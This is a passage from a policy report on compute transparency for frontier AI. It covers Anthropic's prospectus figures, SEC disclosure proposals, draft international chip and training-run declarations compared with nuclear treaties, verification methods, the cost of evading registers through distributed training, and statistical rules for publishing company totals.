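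Most of these fields are rates. A customer can multiply them by the number of tokens it bought, but the public can't calculate a provider's total electricity use without knowing how many tokens the provider processed in total. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, no frontier developer discloses how many tokens a model will process over its lifetime. In the white paper's example of a company that spends $100,000 a year on AI, training accounts for 32 to 56% of emissions, depending on the assumed lifetime total.

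The training field could reveal more about compute than its name suggests. Suppose a developer reports 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the electricity used in training, on a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour:

10,000,000 kg ÷ 0.4 kg per kWh = 25 million kWh

At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that is about 17.9 million chip-hours, or 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The estimate would be less reliable if the developer used other chips or included failed runs and experiments. The white paper notes no agreed rule on which of these runs and experiments to count. It recommends listing training emissions separately from emissions per token, which would at least distinguish training from serving.

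Providers have a commercial reason to resist disclosure, since energy per token reveals how efficient their systems are. But they may also gain from it, because accurate figures would often make them look better. The white paper cites research showing that tests outside real commercial systems overstate the energy used to answer requests by 4 to 20 times.

### What Anthropic's prospectus reveals

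A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a prospectus, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic (2026) filed a confidential draft on 1 June, a public version on 26 October and an amended one on 2 November. Its shares began trading on 19 November. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that OpenAI has filed confidentially, but Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reports that OpenAI doesn't plan to list until next year.

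Anthropic's filing reports spending of $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.33 billion a year earlier. This includes cloud fees, data-centre rent, equipment leases and energy. Readers can also work out quarterly figures. Revenue in the second quarter was about $11.5 billion, or $2.08 per dollar of compute spending, so compute cost about $5.5 billion. That leaves about $3.4 billion for the first quarter, so spending rose by roughly 60% from the first quarter to the second.

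The accounts also give a rough split between serving and research. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion serving paying customers, at most 27% of its compute spending. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost no more than $640 million. The rest, at least $5.93 billion or about two-thirds of the total, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The public had no comparable figure for Anthropic before this filing.

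But the filing does not separate those last three uses, and Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its chips among them. The company describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". A more useful report would give chip-hours for experiments, final training runs, outside customers and internal use. These categories would have to be defined by the purpose of the work, because a model performs the same operations when it writes training data as when it answers a customer. H.R. 8094 would require information on compute for both training and operation, but doesn't specify such a split.

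In an analysis cited in the August white paper, Epoch AI used other developers' prospectuses to estimate that final training runs account for a minority of spending on research compute. A large research budget therefore doesn't imply an equally large model.

Neither serving cost nor revenue measures deployment volume. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold while its serving cost grew 2.3-fold. If the cost per token had halved, for example, the number of tokens would have grown 4.7-fold. The accounts don't include the cost per token, so readers can't calculate the actual growth in tokens.

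### Commitments to buy computing power

The prospectus also lists contracts for future capacity. These are the main ones with stated amounts, according to Tom's Hardware:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Rent, excluding interest |
| SpaceXAI | $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Maximum, with cancellation possible on 90 days' notice after early 2027 |
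| Google | $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Minimum, owed even if unused |
| Amazon | $110 billion | To April 2036 | Minimum, owed even if unused |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Minimum |
| Nscale | $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Maximum, billed as capacity arrives |
| Lambda | $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Approximate total, most of it dependent on a facility lease |

The amounts add up to $637 billion, but the sum mixes minimums with maximums. Two more deals, for Google's TPUs and AMD's chips, could add $145 billion to $170 billion. Anthropic left its total blank in the first public version of the filing. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the amended filing gives about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, while Mint reports $900.9 billion.

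At the end of June, Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments were $265.6 billion, excluding equipment leases and contracts signed later. Anyone comparing two companies' commitments would have to check that both figures included the same types of contract.

The amount due soon is a better guide to growth in computing capacity. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion within 12 months, nearly four times the annual rate of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Capacity may grow by more or less than that, because prices change and some payments may come before delivery.

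Suppliers' filings can reveal the spending of a customer that is still private. In May 2026, before Anthropic had published any accounts, SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity (quoted in Willison, 2026). By October, Anthropic expected to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was available. Such disclosures depend on the supplier being public and the contract being large enough to matter to its investors.

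### From dollars to chips

The prospectus lists the types of chip Anthropic uses, but not how many it uses or their total power in gigawatts. Anthropic's press releases can be more informative. When it announced its Amazon agreement, Anthropic said the deal would secure up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity. At the ratio of computing capacity to power that Epoch AI estimates for Amazon's New Carlisle site, 5 gigawatts would support about 3.2 million H100-equivalents. The figure would be higher with newer chips and lower if some of the capacity went to ordinary processors.

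Spending is harder to convert into a number of chips. If Anthropic's computing cost the equivalent of $2 per H100-hour, including power and buildings, its $8.95 billion would have paid for about a million H100s running throughout the first half of 2026, or half as many at $4. The prospectus gives no average price, and Anthropic says the short-term capacity it buys when demand is high typically costs more per unit.

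The same assumptions give a rough estimate of Anthropic's research computing. At 40% utilisation, $5.93 billion would pay for 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP at $2 per hour, or 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP at $4 per hour. Growth at past rates would put a leading training run in mid-2026 at 2 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The accounts are therefore consistent with Anthropic having spent much of this money on one such run, or all of it on experiments and smaller models.

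Companies that own their chips, such as Amazon and Google, record the purchase as capital spending, a total that also covers land, buildings and equipment for other businesses. They then depreciate the equipment, which means spreading its cost over the years they expect to use it. An annual charge of $5 billion could represent $30 billion of chips with a six-year life or $15 billion with a three-year life. Amazon's cloud business assumes six years for server racks in its carbon accounting, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, though financial accounts may use a different period. Chips still running after their accounting life no longer add to the charge.

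Adding up company accounts can double-count chips, as a chip survey can. If Amazon buys servers and rents them to Anthropic, the same machines appear as capital spending in Amazon's accounts and as compute expenses in Anthropic's. Anthropic's five-year leases from Broadcom could cover most of the chips' useful life, so a survey might count Anthropic as the owner.

### Extending securities disclosure to AI

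*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes using companies' existing SEC filings to reveal more about AI. Listed companies already file an annual report (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) and prompt notices of important events (Form 8-K). A 2023 rule added cybersecurity to these filings, requiring companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material and to describe each year how they manage cyber risks.

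Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to do much the same for AI. Companies would report major AI incidents on Form 8-K and describe their AI strategy, governance, risks and dependencies in the annual report. The SEC would explain which AI matters companies need to disclose and act against misleading claims. To show the need, they collected 7,856 AI-related Form 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025. Nearly all concerned business matters such as partnerships, financial results and contracts for computing power, not risks.

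Compute could appear in the proposed annual section as a dependency, for example if a developer relied on one cloud provider. But Strauss and colleagues don't ask for FLOP or chip counts. They prefer to focus on AI's effects on a company's business rather than on technical thresholds, which they call arbitrary. Unless the SEC added specific compute fields, the reports would only describe large contracts and risks.

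Disclosure would also depend on materiality, the legal test of whether a reasonable investor would probably consider a fact important. A run on 100,000 H100s for 90 days would cost about $430 million at $2 per chip-hour. That is almost 5% of what Anthropic spent on compute in half a year, but only 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with sales of $400 billion. The larger company might reasonably leave it out, even though the run would use 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the threshold in the California and New York laws. A run that was central to the company's plans might still be material, because the test doesn't depend only on size. But the company would first judge this itself, based on what matters to investors.

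The other limit is that private companies don't have to file these reports. The 2012 JOBS Act made it easier for large companies to stay private. Previously, a company had to register once it had 500 shareholders. The threshold is now 2,000, or 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests of income or wealth. Employees paid in shares don't count, and a fund that pools many investors can count as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would reverse these changes so that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't avoid disclosure. Anthropic has since listed by choice, but OpenAI can still keep its accounts private.

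Even listed companies could have to report less often, because President Trump has proposed replacing quarterly reports with half-yearly ones. Strauss and colleagues give more weight to the importance of the information than to its frequency. That is reasonable for incidents that companies report as they happen, but no such event triggers a report of compute spending. With only half-yearly accounts, readers would not have seen that Anthropic's spending rose by about 60% between the first and second quarters of 2026.

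## Proposed international declarations of chips and training runs

National reporting rules give a government figures on companies within its reach. An international agreement would also require governments to share such figures with each other. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), such plans were still concepts or in early negotiation in April 2026. Two are detailed enough to compare, and nuclear arms control gives some idea of how their declarations might work.

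### A draft that would stop frontier training

The more detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI fears that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks, would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. The paper describes its thresholds as best guesses and acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

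Each country would have to declare every cluster with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The clusters covered by the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal were over 6,000 times larger. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, connected by fast links, or working on the same task.

The rules for training runs depend on the amount of compute:

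| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report before the start, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP for later training of an existing model | Banned |

The drafters calculate that 16 H100s running at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A cluster below the declaration threshold would therefore be too slow for most banned training runs.

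The ban starts well below the level at which other rules require a notice. The EU's threshold is ten times higher, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 38 times as much compute as the ban's threshold. The drafters set the threshold low to allow for better algorithms, which, by one estimate they cite, cut the compute needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year.

The draft also has its own way of counting operations, which takes the actual number or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10^23 operations in 32-bit numbers would count as 1.2 × 10^24 and fall under the ban. The European Commission would count it as 6 × 10^23.

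Besides reporting a compute estimate for a permitted run, the country would have to give the Coalition Technical Body, a new international agency, supervised access to all the training code and data. The agency could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities.

Each country would send the agency a register of chips within 120 days of the agreement taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and number of chips in each declared cluster, how they are connected, and serial numbers where available. Before moving chips, countries would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until the agency certified their destruction, so that a country could not remove working chips from it by claiming they were broken.

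The first register would probably be incomplete. In an appendix on finding chips, authorities are expected to be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those above 100 by day 100. They would have two years to find the rest, although the draft's main text sets a 120-day deadline for all of them.

The agency would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Other members would have no such guarantee, even though their own chips would be on the register. The draft does not provide for routine publication. The agency's head could release detailed information from its reviews of AI models, but only if doing so might be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction.

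The drafters also sketch a gradual path to the full agreement, which they call hypothetical. At an early stage, the two countries would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware that runs them and the locations and capacities of data centres. They would also notify each other before major training runs. Other countries could voluntarily report how many data centres and large models they have. This stage involves no ban or permanent inspectors, so governments could try it without accepting the drafters' view of superintelligence.

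### A plan that would let training continue

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* instead proposes letting companies continue frontier training as long as governments know about each run and have assessed its risks. Companies would notify their own government before any run above about 10^26 FLOP. This threshold would rise over time so that it covered only a few models. Governments might later require approval as well.

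An international agency would then align national rules and check that countries applied them. It would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. A separate agreement would bar exports of large quantities of advanced chips to countries that did not comply. Members would track these chips in a registry from manufacture to destruction.

The registry could begin with reports from only Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. These six don't include cloud companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave, but Nvidia's reports would show its sales to both. The main gap would be later resales between companies outside the six.

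| | MIRI draft | Four-institutions plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | All clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | The most advanced AI chips |
| Training runs reported | Above 10^22 FLOP | Above about 10^26 FLOP |
| Fixed ban | Above 10^24 FLOP | None |
| Frequency of chip reports | At least every 90 days | When chips change hands |
| Who receives the information | The agency, the US and China | National governments, which share limited totals |

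The second plan would have governments share only "limited, aggregated information" about data centres and cloud computing. This would protect companies better than MIRI's full register, but other countries could not use the totals to check individual sites. The plan relies instead on random audits of the registry.

It would also reveal less about China. The four-institutions paper describes an agency of American allies as more likely than one that includes China, because of mutual hostility, the export controls and fear of espionage. The members could compare their own figures but would still have to estimate those of China, the country they worry about most. MIRI's draft would give them the Chinese figures, but only if China agreed to foreign inspectors in its data centres.

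### What nuclear states declared

Governments have declared closely guarded stocks before. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty listed by name the warships its members would scrap. Under two later arrangements, one for plutonium and one for nuclear missiles, governments reported figures regularly.

In 1997 nine countries agreed on guidelines for civil plutonium, which the IAEA published the next year as INFCIRC/549. The nine were Belgium, Britain, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. Each was to declare once a year how much separated civil plutonium it held on 31 December. The declaration lists the amounts at reprocessing plants, fuel factories, reactors and other places separately, and the IAEA publishes it under the country's name.

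The guidelines ask countries to round these figures to the nearest 100 kg. Rounding could therefore hide up to 50 kg, which is enough for six bombs if each needs about 8 kg, the figure the IAEA uses. That is a tiny share of Britain's stock of about 140 tonnes. Countries round to the nearest tonne for plutonium still inside spent fuel, which is much harder to use in a weapon.

Rounding would raise the same problem for chips. If governments declared their stocks to the nearest 100,000 H100-equivalents, each figure could be off by up to 50,000, which is more than the 32,500 H100s needed to perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Such figures would show the balance between countries but could not rule out an undeclared run.

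The plutonium guidelines are not a treaty, so a country can stop declaring without breaking one. China declared 40.9 kg for the end of 2016, a more exact figure than the guidelines require, and then stopped. The other countries' declarations did not depend on China's, so they continued.

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which took effect in 2011, was legally binding and far more detailed. Twice a year, the two governments exchanged data on their long-range missiles, launchers and bombers, including types, locations and identification numbers. Each could also carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The public saw three exact totals for each country. These are the figures for 1 September 2022:

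| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 659 | 540 |
| Warheads counted on them | 1,420 | 1,549 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 759 |

These were the last totals that both countries provided. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026. Because the exchange was reciprocal, it could last only as long as both sides were willing to continue it. An exchange of chip data between the United States and China would have the same weakness.

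### Why chips are harder to count than missiles

The New START totals covered about 1,560 launchers and bombers across both countries. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site in New Carlisle alone has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors could check only a random sample of that many serial numbers. If 5% of the declared chips were missing, a sample of 100 would include at least one missing chip more than 99% of the time. But a sample can't reveal chips that a country never declared, and its rivals would worry more about those.

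Chip figures also go out of date much faster. A missile can stay in service for decades, whereas AI chips usually last only a few years. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, a country's stock would grow by about 60% between two half-yearly exchanges and about 27% between two of MIRI's 90-day updates. Growth would be slower under MIRI's full agreement, which would allow limits on yearly chip production.

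Rapid chip turnover helps an agreement in one way. A country can't prepare to break the agreement by stockpiling chips, as it could with plutonium, because the chips would soon be obsolete. The four-institutions plan depends on this. A country that lost access to new chips would fall behind within a few years, so it would have a strong reason to keep reporting.

Governments own their missiles and know where they are, but companies own most AI chips, so a government would have to collect the figures before it could declare them. The Chemical Weapons Convention raised a similar problem, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply. Companies can also resist, as the American pharmaceutical industry did in the 1990s when it lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets.

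The chip supply chain is easier to monitor than the one for nuclear equipment. According to the four-institutions paper, each item on the international list of sensitive nuclear-related goods has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Counting chips at the factory would therefore miss little new production.

### How others could check the figures

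Existing rules rely on companies to report their own compute. Ansari finds that none of the EU, the United States and Britain has set up an independent technical way to verify those figures. An agreement between rivals would need such a way, and the best method depends on the size of the cluster.

Sales records are useful for checking chip stocks of most sizes. Under MIRI's draft, authorities would collect several years of these records from chip designers and server makers, and foreign inspectors could check samples rather than read them all. Smuggled chips would be missing from the records of their final owners. The drafters estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and such a wide range would make a Chinese declaration much harder to verify.

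Power data and satellite images work well for finding the largest sites. The drafters think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about finding those with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Using Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a cluster of 16 H100s needs only about 22 kilowatts, which would not stand out on a commercial building's electricity bill. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection misidentifies other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, as AI training.

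Site visits can settle doubts about a known or suspected location. MIRI's draft would place inspectors and cameras in declared data centres and allow up to 20 inspections a year of suspicious sites in each country. Inspectors would gain access within 24 hours of a decision, but every member of the agreement's governing council would have to consent to that decision. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites.

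The draft models this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but omits the important rule that an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote against it. Under that rule, the accused country can't stop an inspection alone. The draft partly compensates by letting the United States and China run their own intelligence operations and forbidding interference with them. Intelligence may reveal a hidden site, but a visit could better show what the chips there are doing.

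Inspections may also take years to set up. The IAEA now monitors over 700 nuclear facilities and has more than 1,400 cameras, but it agreed on its standard inspection arrangements only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

The most practical way to check reported training compute is to use the records that cloud companies keep for billing. Suppose a provider's records show that a developer used 50 million H100-hours, or about 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the developer declared only one run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have to explain the other 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It might have used that compute for experiments or to answer users' queries. The records can't show which, and they don't cover chips in the developer's own buildings.

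Software can help by classifying computing jobs from patterns in their power use and network traffic. Ansari cites tests in which it identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody in those tests was trying to deceive it. Even at that accuracy, it would raise many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 large computing jobs were training runs and the software was wrong 5% of the time, it would correctly flag 19 and wrongly flag 49 others.

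A meter inside each chip could measure the operations directly. The H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's basic software. One proposal would add up to 10,000 small security blocks to each chip, using less than 1% of its area. Another would put a separate processor between the chip and the outside world, inside a sealed enclosure. This processor would be easier to protect, but engineers don't yet know how much it would slow the chip down.

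Nobody has built a working prototype of a secure meter. Ansari cites estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have meters, so countries could not rely on them for five and a half to eight years. Ansari argues that the meters needn't be impossible to break, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. The IAEA applies the same principle when it puts seals on nuclear material.

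Even a perfect count of operations would not show whether chips were training a model or answering users. MIRI's draft would have inspectors repeat some of the declared work to confirm that it was described correctly. It could also restrict the speed of links between chips, because training needs much faster links than answering users does.

### Does distributed training make the figures unreliable?

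A register of clusters is most useful if large training runs need large clusters. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, tested that assumption with a computer model. The May 2026 study comes from MIRI, which also wrote the draft agreement.

Rahman's model assumes a well-funded developer that wants to avoid reporting. It spreads one run over many sites, each with no more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed, and connects them by ordinary internet links. The run can last up to about two years. The model then reduces the total number of operations in two steps:

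effective compute = operations performed × efficiency

quality-adjusted compute = effective compute × quality factor

Efficiency is below one because chips at distant sites coordinate less well than chips in one building. Small sites also have too little memory for the best size of model, so the developer trains a smaller model for too long, and the extra operations improve it less. The quality factor accounts for this loss. Quality-adjusted compute is the amount of compute that would produce an equally good model in a single well-planned cluster.

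| Target for effective compute | Rule with this threshold | Cost of hardware | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The cost of secret training rises much faster than the compute. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP multiplies the cost by about 19, and going from 10^25 to 10^26 multiplies it by about 120. At 10^26 FLOP, the developer would spend $3.8 billion on hardware for a model about as good as one trained normally with a fifth of the compute. Secret frontier training would therefore be possible but very wasteful. A small company could, however, afford a run just above the threshold of MIRI's proposed ban.

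The estimate for 10^24 FLOP is also the most reliable, because the largest published run of this kind used about half that amount, 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be some 200 times larger than the published one. Rahman took the main efficiency figures from experiments that trained at most 16 copies of a model in parallel, and extrapolated them to up to 250 times as many copies. The study also assumes that the developer has enough good training data and that every site finishes its work on time. Both assumptions make evasion look easier. But methods are improving, and one recent test went better than Rahman's model had predicted.

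The figures for the EU and California are the costs of avoiding a register of clusters as strict as MIRI's, but neither law sets one up. Both laws apply to developers wherever their chips are, so spreading out a run doesn't remove any legal duty and only makes a violation harder to discover.

Rahman rates six countermeasures, separately for private groups and for governments that break an agreement:

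| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

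The ratings are Rahman's judgement, not test results. The study recommends the first four. It rejects the last two because limits on internet speed would affect millions of ordinary users and encrypted traffic reveals too little about what a site is doing.

The study estimates that connections of 10 megabits per second, a tenth of the speed it usually assumes, would raise the hardware cost of an undeclared 10^25 FLOP run from $31 million to about $2.8 billion. The memory limit would require any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s to be registered, even if its chips were slower. Rahman finds that this would raise the cost of the same run by about 50% and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. A version of MIRI's draft already includes this memory limit, although the study describes the draft as counting only computing speed.

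More sites would also mean more staff and suppliers who might report the project. The 10^26 case needs more than 4,700 sites, and a developer would struggle to keep them secret from everyone who installed or maintained them. A government could punish whistleblowers or appeal to their loyalty, which helps explain the low rating in that column.

A registry based on owners would also be harder to avoid than one based on clusters. The 10^26 case uses about 75,000 H100s, but none of its sites would have to be declared under a threshold of 16. If owners had to report once they held 1,000 chips anywhere, the same fleet would be 75 times the threshold. The authorities would still have to count related companies' chips together. Location checks would help them find the chips, but many chips already in use lack the necessary features, and Rahman expects that gap to last until owners replace them.

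## Publishing data when only a few companies report

Government agencies usually protect companies by publishing totals instead of individual answers. A total hides each firm's figure when thousands of small firms report, but for frontier AI, the Commerce Department expected between zero and 15 companies to report under its 2024 proposal. With so few, a company can subtract its own figure from the total and learn a good deal about its largest rival.

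Statisticians have rules for identifying totals that reveal too much about individual companies. For banks, pollution and oil imports, American agencies instead publish figures under the name of each company or facility.

### When a total gives a company away

A common test is the p-percent rule. An agency withholds a total if what remains after removing the two largest reporters is less than p% of the largest:

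total − largest − second largest < (p ÷ 100) × largest

The Census Bureau has used this rule for its economic census but keeps its value of p secret, because anyone who knew it could estimate the withheld figures more closely. The table applies p = 15 to two made-up groups of chip owners.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | 55,000, 38,000 and 7,000 | 45,000, 30,000, 15,000 and 10,000 |
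| Total | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Left after removing the two largest | 7,000 | 25,000 |
| As a share of the largest | 12.7% | 56% |
| Decision | Withhold | Publish |

In the first group, the second-largest company can subtract its own 38,000 chips from the total, which leaves 62,000 for the largest and smallest companies combined. If it attributed all 62,000 to the largest company, it would overestimate that company's stock by only 7,000 chips, or 12.7%. In the second group, the same subtraction leaves 70,000 chips, of which 25,000 belong to two smaller companies, so attributing them all to the largest company would overestimate its stock by 56%.

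The rule uses the second-largest company's figure because no other rival can subtract as much from the total. The smallest company in the first group would learn only that the other two have 93,000 chips between them. If only two companies report, nothing remains after subtracting their figures, so the total always fails the rule.

The p-percent rule assumes that companies know little about their smaller rivals, only that their combined stock is between zero and twice the true figure. In AI they often know more, because Epoch AI publishes estimates for named companies. The pq rule, which EIA has used for many of its surveys, allows for this. Suppose the second-largest company in the second group can already estimate the combined stock of the two smaller companies to within 20%, or 5,000 chips. It can then estimate the largest company's stock to within 5,000 chips, which is 11% of 45,000.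 At p = 15, the agency should withhold the total, even though it passed the p-percent rule.

Cloud providers can infer even more. If the company with 30,000 chips also hosted the two smaller companies' machines, it would know how many chips they had and could calculate exactly how many the largest company had.

Withholding one figure may not be enough to keep it secret. Suppose the first group's chips are all in Texas and the second group's are all in Virginia. If the agency withheld the Texas total but published 100,000 for Virginia and 200,000 for the two states combined, anyone could find the missing number by subtraction. The agency would have to withhold the Virginia total too, although it passed the test. Statisticians call this second withholding complementary suppression. Subtracting one survey's total from the next can also reveal roughly how many chips a company added. If only one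 company opened a large site between the two surveys, most of the increase would be that company's new chips.

Asking companies to waive confidentiality doesn't solve the problem. In Texas, only six of more than 400 projects agreed to be named. Even if all but one had agreed, a published total would have exposed the last one's data.

### Which AI totals an agency could publish

The number of companies matters less than how unequal their holdings are. By Epoch AI's estimate, five companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Everyone else owned the other 29%, so at least that much would remain after removing the two largest owners. The largest owner had less than 71%, so the remainder would be more than 40% of its stock (29 ÷ 71). A worldwide total would therefore pass at p = 15, however the 71% was split among the five.

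Narrower totals would often fail the p-percent rule. Google holds most of the TPUs it designed, and Amazon uses Trainium mostly in its own cloud, so a total for either chip would come close to one company's figure. A total for all training runs above 10^26 FLOP in one quarter might cover only one or two developers. An agency that followed the rule could show how fast the industry was growing but would have to withhold many of the details that researchers want.

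The agency collecting the data could also publish totals based on only a few companies' reports, accepting the risk of exposing individual companies' data. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) does this for oil. Its *Supporting Statement for Petroleum Supply Reporting System* (2026) explains that some of its statistics come from fewer than three companies, or mostly from one or two large ones, and that a knowledgeable person may be able to estimate what a company reported. EIA publishes them anyway because the usual rules for protecting company data would remove so much regional detail that the statistics would lose much of their value. It tells companies about this policy when it collects the data.

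In 2026 EIA extended the policy to the raw materials used in biofuels, after the industry repeatedly asked for more detailed data. Companies that worry about exposing their own data may also want to see data about other companies. EIA could not easily apply the policy to its proposed data-centre survey, because it plans to collect those answers under a stricter confidentiality law.

### Four sets of reports that name names

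These American programmes publish individual figures even where a few companies dominate:

| | Bank accounts | Greenhouse gases | Toxic releases | Oil imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Every insured bank | About 8,200 large emitters | More than 21,000 facilities | About 290 importers |
| Threshold | None | Usually 25,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year | Varies by chemical | Usually one barrel |
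| Normal deadline | 30 days after each quarter | 31 March for the previous year | 1 July for the previous year | 20th of the next month |
| Publication | Soon after filing | Usually in the autumn | First data about five weeks after the deadline | About two months after the month reported |
| What stays confidential | A few items | Some production data | A chemical's identity, if the company justifies it | Nothing on the monthly import form |
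| Status in late 2026 | In force | Repeal proposed, reports postponed | In force and expanding | In force |

The bank reports, known as call reports, contain each bank's balance sheet and income. Federal law requires all insured institutions to file four a year (FDIC, *Supporting Statement*). Banks with less than $5 billion in assets generally file a shorter form (Federal Reserve, *OMB Supporting Statement*). In June 2026, banks still had 30 days to file (Compliance Alliance, 2026), and some with foreign offices had a few more.

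Regulators publish bank data quickly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in 2007 that each bank's data would appear online soon after the bank filed, starting about 15 days after the quarter ended. OCC (2007) also gives a longer limit of 35 days for banks with foreign offices. Regulators then publish a second report comparing each bank with similar banks, usually within 48 hours of a successful filing, according to the FFIEC, which coordinates the regulators.

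The four largest banks hold roughly 40% of the industry's assets, yet anyone can look up their accounts as easily as a small bank's. The exceptions to disclosure are narrow and include some items used to set large banks' insurance premiums. Supervisors' ratings of the banks are also confidential.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs both pollution programmes. Its greenhouse-gas programme covers large industrial sites and suppliers whose fuels or gases would cause emissions on the same scale (J. J. Keller, *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline*, 2026). It covers about 8,200 emitters (Chemnick, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, 2026). Under the Clean Air Act, companies cannot keep emissions data secret, though EPA keeps confidential some of the production figures used to calculate emissions.

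This programme may be ending. In September 2025 EPA proposed to drop 46 categories of emitters and suppliers permanently, according to its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). Parts of the oil and gas industry would stay in the programme but not have to report again until 2034. EPA had not made a final decision by late October 2026, but it had twice postponed the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions, first to 30 October 2026 and then to 10 March 2027.

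National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026) reports that EPA gave two reasons for the second delay: it needed time to consider more than 50,000 comments, and its electronic reporting system would not be ready. Two environmental groups sued over the delay on 22 October. Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026) reports that many companies want the programme to survive at least in part. EPA has so far kept the duty to report but left the public without a year's figures. The same could happen just as easily to a series of compute data.

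The Toxics Release Inventory has fared better. Congress created it in 1986, and it covers facilities in certain industries that make or use listed chemicals above a yearly threshold. For most chemicals, this is 25,000 pounds for making or processing and 10,000 pounds for other uses. EPA's *Businesses Now Required to Track and Disclose Releases of PFHxS* (2026) announced that the list had gained another chemical, with a threshold of only 100 pounds. Facilities had to report their 2024 releases by 1 July 2025, and EPA (2025) published the first data on 5 August.

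A facility's absence from EPA's toxics inventory doesn't prove that it released nothing, since EPA warns that it may be below the reporting threshold, exempt or late. PRIA's *EPA Adds Certain PFAS to Toxics Inventory for 2026 Reporting Requirements* describes how companies can claim that a chemical's identity is confidential. Even then, the quantity released is public.

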